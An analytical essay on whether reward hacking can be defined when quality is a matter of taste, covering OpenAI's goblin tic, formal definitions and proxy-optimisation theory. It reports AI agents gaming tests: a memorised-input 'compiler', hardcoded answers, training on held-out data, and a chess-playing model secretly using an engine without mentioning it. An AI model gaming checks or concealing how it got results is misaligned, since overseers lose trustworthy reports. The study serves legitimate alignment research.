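# Can reward hacking be defined where there is no fact of the matter about quality?

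## Reward hacking and the problem that taste poses for it

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system learns during training to earn high scores in a way that its developers did not intend, without achieving what the scores were supposed to measure. Researchers first described it in games and simulated robots, and more recently in programming, where people can usually check whether the system did its job. Developers now also train models on scores for humour, prose style, fiction and images, where it is much less clear what a high score could fail to measure. In April 2026, OpenAI published a small and unusually well documented case when it explained why its models kept mentioning goblins.

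### The goblin case

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit first became clear in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can rise that much and still be rare, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

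With GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentions of the creatures rose again, this time concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in the average Nerdy response as in the average response elsewhere.

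The instructions account for part of this, since they told the model to be whimsical. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The score that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to be higher for the outputs with those words.

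OpenAI had applied that score only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, which is good evidence that the style spread beyond the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop. Playful answers scored well, some of them mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Developers then reused some of the model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example texts, and this reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins. It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The loop is more likely than most explanations, but OpenAI describes no training run in which it broke the loop and measured the difference.

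OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company used an instruction in Codex instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

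People disagreed about whether any of this was bad. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) reprinted a list of personal instructions to ChatGPT that now ends "And don't mention goblins!" Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, "even charming", and that people differ on whether the quirk is delightful or annoying. Its post includes a command that starts Codex without the anti-goblin lines.

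### How scores shape a model

OpenAI had described the general method, reinforcement learning, a year earlier in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers start with a model that can already write, have it write several responses to a prompt, and rate them. They then adjust the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely, and repeat this over many prompts. The procedure gives the model no information about why a response scored well. If a feature of the text tends to go along with high scores, training tends to make that feature more common, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, when a joke that mentions a goblin scores well, training makes mentions of goblins more likely along with the joke.

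The *policy* is the trained model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, and training changes that rule. The *judge* is whatever assigns the score. It may be a person who picks the better of two answers, a *reward model* (a second model trained to predict such choices), or a language model instructed to grade. The *training judge* is the judge whose scores the policy learns to raise. In the goblin case, the Nerdy score was the part of the training judge that mattered.

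The score is a *proxy reward*, which developers use because they cannot measure what they really want, or cannot measure it often enough. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stands in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). The *true reward* is what the proxy stands in for, written as a function that would give every output the score it deserves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an unobserved objective that captures "what developers actually want". Problems can arise when the proxy and the true reward rank two responses differently, because training follows the proxy.

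*Reward hacking* usually means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails to raise the true reward or lowers it. In one old example, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. DeepMind (2020), which called this "specification gaming", blamed such behaviour on a badly specified task, not on the learning algorithm. It also pointed out that finding an unexpected way to reach a stated objective can be a good sign, because it shows ingenuity. The unexpected solution becomes a problem when it comes "at the expense of the intended outcome". The definition therefore depends on there being an intended outcome, because without one nothing distinguishes an exploit from a clever solution.

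Rogero lists the goblins among his cases of reward hacking, and a forum post, *The goblins are the paperclips*, treats them as specification gaming that spread from one setting to others. This classification is understandable, because a narrow score favoured a surface feature, the policy produced more of it, and the feature turned up where nobody had asked for it. But neither Rogero nor the post identifies a true reward that went down.

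### Programming, where someone can check

In programming one can usually supply it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format up to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as its budget allowed. The researchers kept back a second set of tests that the agent never saw. For a database, the visible tests checked each type of query command separately, and the hidden tests combined the commands in one query, as a real user would. The measure of hacking is a subtraction:

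gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The difference between the visible and hidden scores is meaningful because the hidden tests add no requirement that is missing from the specification, and every task has a reference program that passes both sets. An agent that met the specification would therefore have a gap of zero. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. On tasks with a reference program of under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, which means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs, and recognising that it does not work requires no opinion about what makes a compiler good.

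The measure gives an agent that honestly tried to make the parts work together and failed the same positive gap as an agent that cheated. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if some of the gap is due to incompetence. Hidden tests may also be less necessary than they seem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming problems on which agents could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers straight into the code. They found that a language-model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cases, and that hidden tests improved on it only minimally. But these are difficulties in detecting the hack. A program with the expected answers written into it does not solve the problem, whether or not anyone notices, and if the judge gets a case wrong, a programmer can read the code and correct the judgment.

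A paragraph with three goblins in it can't crash the way a program can. No specification limits the number of goblins to two, and there is no correct reference paragraph to compare it with.

### Drift and decline

If there is no fact about how many goblins are too many, what did the model hack?

If the true reward is what the designers want, there is some case for calling the goblins reward hacking. OpenAI did not want so many of them, took steps to remove them, and says that it gave creature metaphors high rewards "unknowingly". But its wishes were too indefinite to settle the question. OpenAI asked for playful language, and a goblin metaphor is playful language, so within the Nerdy setting the judge was arguably rewarding what the company had requested. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone had decided beforehand how many goblins were appropriate. OpenAI also wants to please its users,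 whose preferences differ. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

The word "hacking" combines two claims. The first is that the models' style drifted without anyone intending it. OpenAI's figures establish this very well, and even a reader who loves goblins can accept it. The second is that the writing got worse. The figures don't bear on this claim, since the 175% figure would have been the same if every user had been delighted.

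Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of such habits, propose measuring the two things separately. For any pattern, such as a word or a stock phrase, they define

incidence = responses that contain the pattern ÷ all responses

unwarranted incidence = responses in which someone judges at least one use of the pattern unnecessary or inappropriate ÷ all responses

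A computer can measure incidence by searching the text. Unwarranted incidence needs human judgement, and the review asks researchers to report how far their annotators agreed and which cases they could not resolve. OpenAI must have made some judgements of this kind when it decided that the frogs were warranted. A frog in an answer about ponds is an easy case. A goblin that stands for a software bug is harder, because hardly any metaphor is strictly necessary, and a rule that allowed only the necessary ones would strip most good prose of its metaphors. When annotators disagree about that goblin, unwarranted incidence has a different value for each way of settling the disagreement.

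*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that a model trained on human feedback uses considerably more than the same model without that training. It then showed that human evaluators preferred texts containing many of these words to texts containing few. The study does not establish why. The evaluators may have liked such words, or they may have been skimming unfamiliar text and using the words as a quick sign of quality, in which case a longer look might have changed their minds. The recorded choices would be the same in either case, so they cannot show whether training gave people a style they enjoy or exploited their haste.

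Some complaints about a model's manner are easier to settle. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o sycophantic. Users in a trial had seemed to like the update, but OpenAI reported that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had grounds for objecting to the update that did not depend on anyone's taste in prose. Its post on the goblins cites no harms or written standard.

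Whether a change counts as reward hacking affects what a developer should do next. If the model hacked its reward, the judge is faulty and needs repair. If the model moved from one acceptable style to another, a setting that lets users choose may be the better response. OpenAI did some of both when it removed the Nerdy score and published the command that brings the goblins back. It was also lucky that the habit was easy to find. *The goblins are the paperclips* observes that people noticed it because it involved a single noun. A drift in how a model formats its answers or frames an ambiguous question would be much harder to spot, and someone would still have to decide whether the change was for the worse.

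One can try four tests without first deciding the right number of goblins. The first is to check whether an output contains text aimed at the judge instead of the task, such as a claim that it meets every requirement. The second is to compare the training judge's scores with those of a held-out judge, whose scores the developers never use in training. The third is to look at where and how much human readers disagree about the outputs. The fourth is to ask what people would prefer under other conditions, such as longer exposure or more information.

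## What the standard definitions need from a true reward

These tests would be unnecessary if someone could write down the true reward. We could then score the policy before and after training and check whether the true reward had fallen. The formal definitions of reward hacking all rely on this kind of comparison, but some need a full numerical scale, while others could work with a ranking that has gaps. The difference matters when the true reward is the quality of a short story.

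### The definition in symbols

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. In its setting, a system chooses actions one at a time and collects rewards as it goes. A language model's actions are the words it writes, and its reward usually arrives once, at the end of the text. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Its *expected return*, J(π), is the average total reward it collects. For a model that receives one score per story, this is the average score of its stories.

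Write J₁ for the expected return under the proxy and J₂ for the expected return under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no change between policies in the set does this, the rewards are *unhackable*. Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, not of a model. To find out whether a particular model hacked its reward, we have to check whether its policies from before and after training satisfy the two inequalities.

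Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. This makes the pair of reward functions hackable. But if the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless if what it leaves out isn't worth too much.

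### Why almost every pair is hackable

The harmless proxy stops being harmless if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or do nothing. Its expected return is 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen returns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so switching from that to the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

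Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. If the set contains all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank every policy in the same order or when one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same value. This is because the expected return is a weighted sum, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy takes the action that earns it. Each reward function therefore has one direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. If one person wants to go north and another north-east, a walk slightly south of east takes the second person forward and the first back. Such a walk exists unless the two want to go in exactly the same direction.

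The theorem still applies if we consider only the policies that come close to the highest possible proxy score, because some of them can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving that set. Finite sets are the main exception. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition, which is that the policies, plotted by how often they take each action, must not all lie on one line. On a line, two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or reverse each other. A developer who only has to choose among five saved versions of a model could therefore have an imperfect but unhackable proxy. But training a language model is much closer to the case where the theorem applies, because the model ordinarily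 gives every possible next word some probability, and training can shift those probabilities by any small amount.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if it would never come up in training. They suggest counting a reversal only when the true reward differs by more than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out such a tolerance for a related problem, in which the system plans with an inaccurate model of its surroundings. To set a tolerance for prose, someone would have to say how much worse one batch of stories is than another, in meaningful units.

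### Two readers with different tastes

The definition is also symmetrical, so swapping J₁ and J₂ leaves the same pairs hackable. It doesn't specify which of the two rewards is the true one. That information has to come from outside the definition, and in the robot's case it comes from the owner of the house.

If two readers score a model's stories and only one of them enjoys goblins, a policy that learns to please either reader may lower the other's score. Each reader's scores are hackable with respect to the other's. By the theorem, the same holds for any two readers unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is indifferent between them all.

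They needn't disagree about a single story. Suppose that both readers rank three stories in the same order but give them different scores:

| | Story X | Story Y | Story Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Reader 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

One policy always writes Y. Another writes X half the time and Z half the time, which averages 5 for both readers. Reader 1 prefers the first policy, by 9 to 5, and Reader 2 prefers the second, by 5 to 1. Reader 1 likes dependable writing, while Reader 2 will accept many failures for an occasional masterpiece. Their scores are still hackable, even though this is a difference in taste.

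Hackability is therefore almost universal between readers, so it can't separate the cases that a developer wants to separate. The developer has to decide whose score to treat as the true reward before the definition gives a useful answer. In an example from *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a policy trained on two scores at once drifted towards whichever was easier to raise. When the assumed true reward gave 90% of the weight to the harder score, it first rose and then fell towards 0.19, while a policy that kept to the harder score would have earned 0.83. The paper classes the drift as hacking whenever the true reward favours the harder score, but the same policy would be a success if the true reward favoured the easier one. The easier score was never correctness in these experiments, so there was a good reason to favour the harder one. It is hard to see what the reason would be if the two scores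 were whimsy and restraint.

### Measuring from a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, narrowed the usual informal definition for two reasons. First, training a model on the true reward multiplied by −1 would certainly lower the true reward, but it would be odd to call this hacking a proxy, since the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy. Second, a model whose outputs are merely mediocre hasn't necessarily hacked anything. So a definition needs a test for what counts as a proxy and a threshold below which the true reward counts as low.

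Laidlaw and colleagues take both from a *base policy*, which for a language model is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the base policy's outputs. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy π whose true reward is lower than the base policy's:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a few automated cars earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Among ordinary human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely and the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

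This departs less from Skalse and colleagues than it may seem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies their definition to a set of just two policies, the trained one and a reference. With only one change to examine, it is no longer true that nearly every proxy is hackable. But the choice of reference still matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure harm against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, and point out that a result can be beneficial without being the best possible. A new story-writing model might be worse than last year's model but much better than no model, so whether the reader has lost anything would depend on the reference.

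A reference policy sets the baseline, but the inequality still needs someone to supply R. In their experiment with a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train a policy on the large reward model for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack that one too with enough optimisation. The substitution is sensible for comparing training methods, but it means that the "true reward" in the experiment was also a proxy, though a better one.

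If two readers' tastes replace the single true reward, each reader has a separate correlation and a separate threshold. One reader might have disliked playful answers from the start. A score for playfulness may correlate negatively with this reader's taste across the base policy's outputs. If so, the score was never a proxy for that taste, and training on it can't count as reward hacking for this reader. Another reader might have enjoyed the first few goblins and grown tired of them as they multiplied. For this reader, the score was a reasonable proxy and then stopped being one, which is the problem the definition is meant to capture.

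Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee that one could apply to each reader in turn. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's outputs, and let χ² measure how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the base policy's. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose that training raises the proxy by 2 and that χ² is 9. A reader whose scores correlate with the proxy at 0.8 is certain to have gained at least 0.25. For a reader at 0.5 the formula gives about −1.2, so that reader may have lost a good deal. One could estimate r by asking each reader to score a sample of the base model's outputs, and the bound would then hold without anyone scoring the new ones. It would still be a bound on two separate gains, with nothing to say which of them is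 the gain in quality.

### Whether anyone has a true reward

The discussion so far has assumed that each reader at least has a definite score for everything. Marklund and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, saying that a person could in principle write out a complete specification of her own preferences, given enough time. On this view, she is uncertain about her preferences only because she hasn't finished specifying them.

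Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in his series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.) A person is a physical system, and to infer what she wants, one has to choose a way of modelling her. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that even exact knowledge of her brain would leave room for different inferences. For example, a reader says she hates cliffhangers, then stays up until three in the morning to find out what happens. She may dislike them and have a weak will, or she may like them and be slightly embarrassed about it. Each description treats a different part of her behaviour as the mistake, and there need not be a single right one. Steiner thinks several descriptions can be acceptable models of the same person, rather than rival guesses at "the One True story", and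 one can only compare the values inferred from one model with those inferred from another.

Steiner concedes that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law don't raise this difficulty. In most of them, people were simply wrong about what a proxy would lead to, and it does no harm to describe them as if they had true values. On any reasonable account, the makers of the boat race wanted the boat to finish. The difficulty arises when reasonable accounts of what people want differ, as they often do in matters of taste.

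One reply is that the theorems about proxies are warnings, so they can assume the most favourable case, in which a precise true reward exists. If optimising a proxy is risky even then, the risk is unlikely to disappear when no such reward exists. This is a good defence of the theorems, but it doesn't help much with classifying an actual model. That requires knowing whether the true reward fell, which can't be checked if the reward function was only assumed for the sake of argument.

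An AI system can fail to do what a person wants even if there is no fact about what she wants overall. Suppose she asks a model for a sonnet and gets four pages of random punctuation. On any acceptable account of her taste, she didn't want this, and that is enough to make it a fact that the model failed her. Another reply is that such failures show there must be a fact about what she wants overall, because without one there would be no fact about whether a system was aligned with her, and so no alignment problem. But it doesn't follow from these failures that a single function exists that scores everything she might ever read.

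### How much of a true reward is enough

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Sven Neth, 2026) studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features. In the simplest case there are two, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, and neither feature can go below 0. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3. The model allows any route towards the highest proxy score, including the following one.

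| x (the proxy) | y | 2^x + 2^y | True utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, and true utility rises with the proxy. Once they run out, x can rise only if y falls, and each further gain in x requires a larger loss of y. Giving up the last whole unit of beauty raises happiness by less than 0.08. True utility ends at about 4.25, below both the 6 it started from and the 6.64 available at x = y = 3.32.

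The end point follows from a general result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If every feature uses some of a shared, limited resource, maximising the proxy pushes every feature that the proxy omits to its lowest possible value. Otherwise one could reduce an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resource on a feature that the proxy includes, and score higher. Something similar can happen in a paragraph of fixed length, where words about goblins leave less room for the explanation.

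But this doesn't show that maximising the proxy is bad. If the world had started at x = 2 and y = 2, it would have ended at the same point, and true utility would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth compares three conditions that might establish that maximising the proxy is bad, and works out how far one can alter the true utility function without affecting whether each condition holds. The more one can alter it, the less one has to assume about the true reward.

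| Condition | What has to hold | What the true utility must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | For any level of utility, the affordable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set | A scale |
| Actual Balance | Some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start | An order, possibly incomplete |
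| Minimal Balance | In every best feasible state, some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum | Only which states are best |

Compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition, requires utility to have a scale like temperature's, where the zero and the unit are arbitrary but the relative sizes of differences are not. Neth objects that it's a poor guide to when proxies fail. It holds in the example that starts at (2, 2), where nothing gets worse. And it no longer holds if all the utilities are squeezed into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order, although the proxy still leads to the same corner and everyone ranks that corner as before.

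Actual Balance fits the example much better. It holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and it fails from (2, 2). When it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. It needs only an order, and Neth notes that the order "need not be complete", so pairs of states that don't involve the starting point can go unranked. This makes it easier to apply to questions of taste. A reader only has to judge that the stories from before training were better than any story without a plot. She doesn't have to say whether a comic sketch is better than an elegy, or by how much.

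Minimal Balance assumes even less about the true utility, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that maximising the proxy misses the best state. It holds from (2, 2), where maximising the proxy still brings an improvement. In literature it may be harder to apply than Actual Balance, because a reader can be quite sure that the old drafts were better than the new ones and still have no idea what the best possible draft would look like.

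Measuring a loss requires more than establishing that one occurred. Neth measures the loss from maximising the proxy in two ways, against the starting point (here 6 − 4.25 = 1.75) and against the best feasible state (about 2.4). Both measures are subtractions, so they again require the scale.

These results concern what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely, but developers stop well before that. Neth's practical suggestion, "chill optimization", is to raise the proxy until things start to get worse and then stop. This requires only that someone can tell whether things are getting better or worse. Neth admits that this is often hard, since the effects may be delayed or have other causes. When there are several readers, the same change can also make things better for one and worse for another.

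### A set of acceptable standards

If an incomplete order is enough, we can get one without choosing a true reward by taking several complete orders and keeping only the comparisons on which they all agree. An *acceptable standard* is one of several ways of ranking outputs, none of which is more correct than the others. It might be one reader's taste, or one of several acceptable descriptions of a single reader's taste. Because the definitions compare policies, each standard must also rank policies. For instance, a reader could look at a batch of stories from each policy and say which batch is better.

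Suppose training moves a model from policy π to policy π′ and the proxy rises. If every acceptable standard ranks π′ below π, the change is a hack by all of them. If none does, it is not a hack. Otherwise, it is a hack by some standards and not by others.

This copies a rule from *supervaluationism*, an approach to vagueness in the philosophy of language. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed roughly that a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the word precise. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, "Herbert is bald" is true on some ways of drawing the line and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. A compound sentence can still be true when its parts lack a truth value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on vagueness). For example, "Either Herbert is bald or he isn't" is true wherever one draws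 the line.

In a small example, a model is trained on taste. Policies A to D come from successive stages of its training, and the acceptable standards are those of three readers.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Reader 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Reader 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Reader 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The proxy rises at every step. All three readers' scores also rise from A to B, so that step is not a hack. From C to D, the proxy rises by 1 and all three readers' scores fall, so that step is a hack by every standard. From B to C, the scores of Readers 1 and 2 fall while Reader 3's rises, so that step is a hack by two of the three standards, and the definition gives no further sense in which it is one.

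The readers disagree about which policy was best. Readers 1 and 2 would have stopped training at B, and Reader 3 would have stopped at C. D comes after the best stopping point on every standard, but that point differs between standards. A developer can therefore be certain that training went on too long even if there is no fact about exactly when it should have ended.

Averaging the readers' scores doesn't settle whether the step from B to C is a hack, because the result depends on how widely each reader spreads their scores. The mean falls from 6.33 to 5, which looks like a hack. If Reader 3 gave C a 13 instead of an 8, Reader 3's ranking of the four policies would stay the same, but the mean would rise from 6.33 to 6.67 and the verdict would flip. Averaging treats one point from Reader 1 as worth the same as one point from Reader 3, and anyone who averages has to justify that. The verdicts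 from the set of standards wouldn't change, because they use only the rankings.

An average would make more sense if one of the readers were right and nobody knew which. There might then be a two-in-three chance that the step from B to C was a hack, and more evidence could in principle move that chance towards zero or one. Marklund and colleagues treat a designer's preferences this way, as a single unknown function with a probability distribution over what it might be. On Steiner's view there is no hidden answer, so adding readers would measure the split more precisely but never resolve it.

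From C to D, all three readers' scores fell while the proxy rose. A weighted average of their scores would have fallen, so the proxy must respond to something in the text that none of these readers values. The change from B to C doesn't support the same conclusion, because the judge may share Reader 3's taste.

The goblins look most like the step from B to C. Users were divided about them, though OpenAI published no comparison in which a panel of readers judged whole batches of answers from before and after. Laidlaw and colleagues note that language models eventually produce nonsensical responses when training pushes a learned reward too far. Those responses are the clearest candidates for a hack by every standard, because it is hard to find a reader who prefers them.

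### Who decides which standards are acceptable

The verdicts depend heavily on which readers are on the list. Without Reader 3, the step from B to C becomes a hack on every standard. If we add a fourth reader whose scores match the proxy exactly, the step from C to D is no longer a hack on every standard, and neither is any other change that raises the proxy. Adding a standard can break a unanimous verdict but never create one, so a developer can easily avoid the charge of hacking by accepting a wide range of standards.

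Fine's paper doesn't help much here, because it takes the notion of an admissible way of making a word precise as basic and doesn't define it. This matters little for "bald", because competent speakers agree that Yul Brynner was bald and that Mick Jagger is not, and they would reject any definition that reversed the two. Taste has fewer such clear cases, and disagreements about it are also of a different kind. Fine describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning", which people could repair by deciding how to use the word, but two readers who agree on what every word means can still disagree about goblins. The set of standards uses Fine's rule for combining verdicts and leaves open what a judgement of taste is about.

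The developers have some claim to draw up the list, since the usual definition identifies the true reward with what they want, but they also have an interest in the result. Users have a claim because the writing is for them. When a model writes for one person, the list shrinks to the acceptable descriptions of that person's taste. Steiner suggests that people's preferences about how others should interpret them, which he calls meta-preferences, should guide how we model them. For example, a reader might ask a developer to go by the books she keeps and not by what she clicks on at midnight, which would remove one description from the list. Steiner acknowledges that this is circular, because one has to interpret the reader to learn how she wants to be interpreted, but he thinks the circle is acceptable. His suggestion only helps with one reader at a time, because Reader 1's wishes about how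 to be interpreted are no reason to leave out Reader 3.

Whoever draws up the list of standards, the developers should fix it before training, so that nobody can add a standard afterwards because it favors the model's output. They should leave out the training judge and anything derived from it, because no policy would count as reward hacking if the list included a standard that always agrees with the proxy. Each standard should also be one that someone applies to other writing, since it is possible to invent a standard by which any given output is excellent.

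Doubtful cases will remain, and for those we can check whether the verdict stays the same when the list changes. The step from C to D is a hack on every standard no matter which one of the three readers we remove, so we can object to D without first settling whether Reader 3 has acceptable taste. The verdict on the step from B to C depends on whether we include Reader 3.

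## Sorting a task into what has an answer and what does not

A set of acceptable standards gives a clear verdict only where the standards agree, so a developer should find out early which parts of a task allow more than one standard. People say there is "no fact of the matter" about quality in four situations. In the first, there is a fact but nobody has measured it. In the second, the instruction is unclear, and the answer depends on what its author meant. In the third, there is a fact about one audience but none about readers in general. Only the fourth really lacks a fact, because careful, informed people who understand the question still disagree and nothing they could learn would settle it.

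### A fact that nobody has measured

"Research taste" sounds about as hard to measure as taste in prose. Researchers use the phrase for a sense of which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a way to measure part of it. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model, and a program that scores every solution. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, so that differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline:

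compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a given score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Without such a test, it might have seemed a matter of opinion whether a model or an expert had better taste in experiments. Because the problems had rules and scores, Jaffe and Sherburn could also look for reward hacking in the ordinary sense. An AI auditor flagged solutions that had earned their scores by breaking the rules, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The most common violation was training on data the rules set aside for checking.

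The benchmark supplies the problems, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. That question may have a factual answer too, but finding it could take years. In the meantime one can ask experts, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did with proposals for AI safety research. When the experts judged alone, their estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, barely above chance. After they had discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement on the judgements they felt strongly about was 68%. Partners persuading each other can't be the only reason, because agreement was measured between researchers from different pairs. Some of the earlier disagreement came from misreading a proposal, and some was about whether a technique would work. Neither is really a difference of taste, because rereading would fix the first kind and an experiment could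 settle the second.

Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals with a large gap in scores, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over the disputed pairs.

Stories also have unmeasured facts. A developer could find out how many readers finish a story, or how many remember it a week later. These facts don't settle how good the story is, but a quick rating is a poor substitute for them if they are what the developer cares about.

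### An instruction with two readings

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. In all 20 runs the model used a chess engine to help it play. It won 19 games, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

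A model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, even though using the engine looks like cheating. Hoang therefore added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, without forbidding the engine. In five new runs, the model read the definition, never used the engine and lost every game. To find a shorter wording, Hoang tried 41 versions three times each, then the five most promising ones ten more times. The model used the engine in one game out of ten with "your own reasoning" in place of "your ability", and in three out of ten with a file that said only "Your own knowledge".

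The experiment shows that the model mostly kept to the restriction once someone stated it. It doesn't show how the model understood the original wording, and the model didn't mention the engine in any of the 20 games, which is some reason for suspicion. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objected that people who rely on an AI system can't try every phrasing until one works. They need to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. This is a good objection to trusting the model, but it assumes that there was an intended reading. Hoang more or less agrees that there was one, since a test of chess ability implies that the player chooses the moves.

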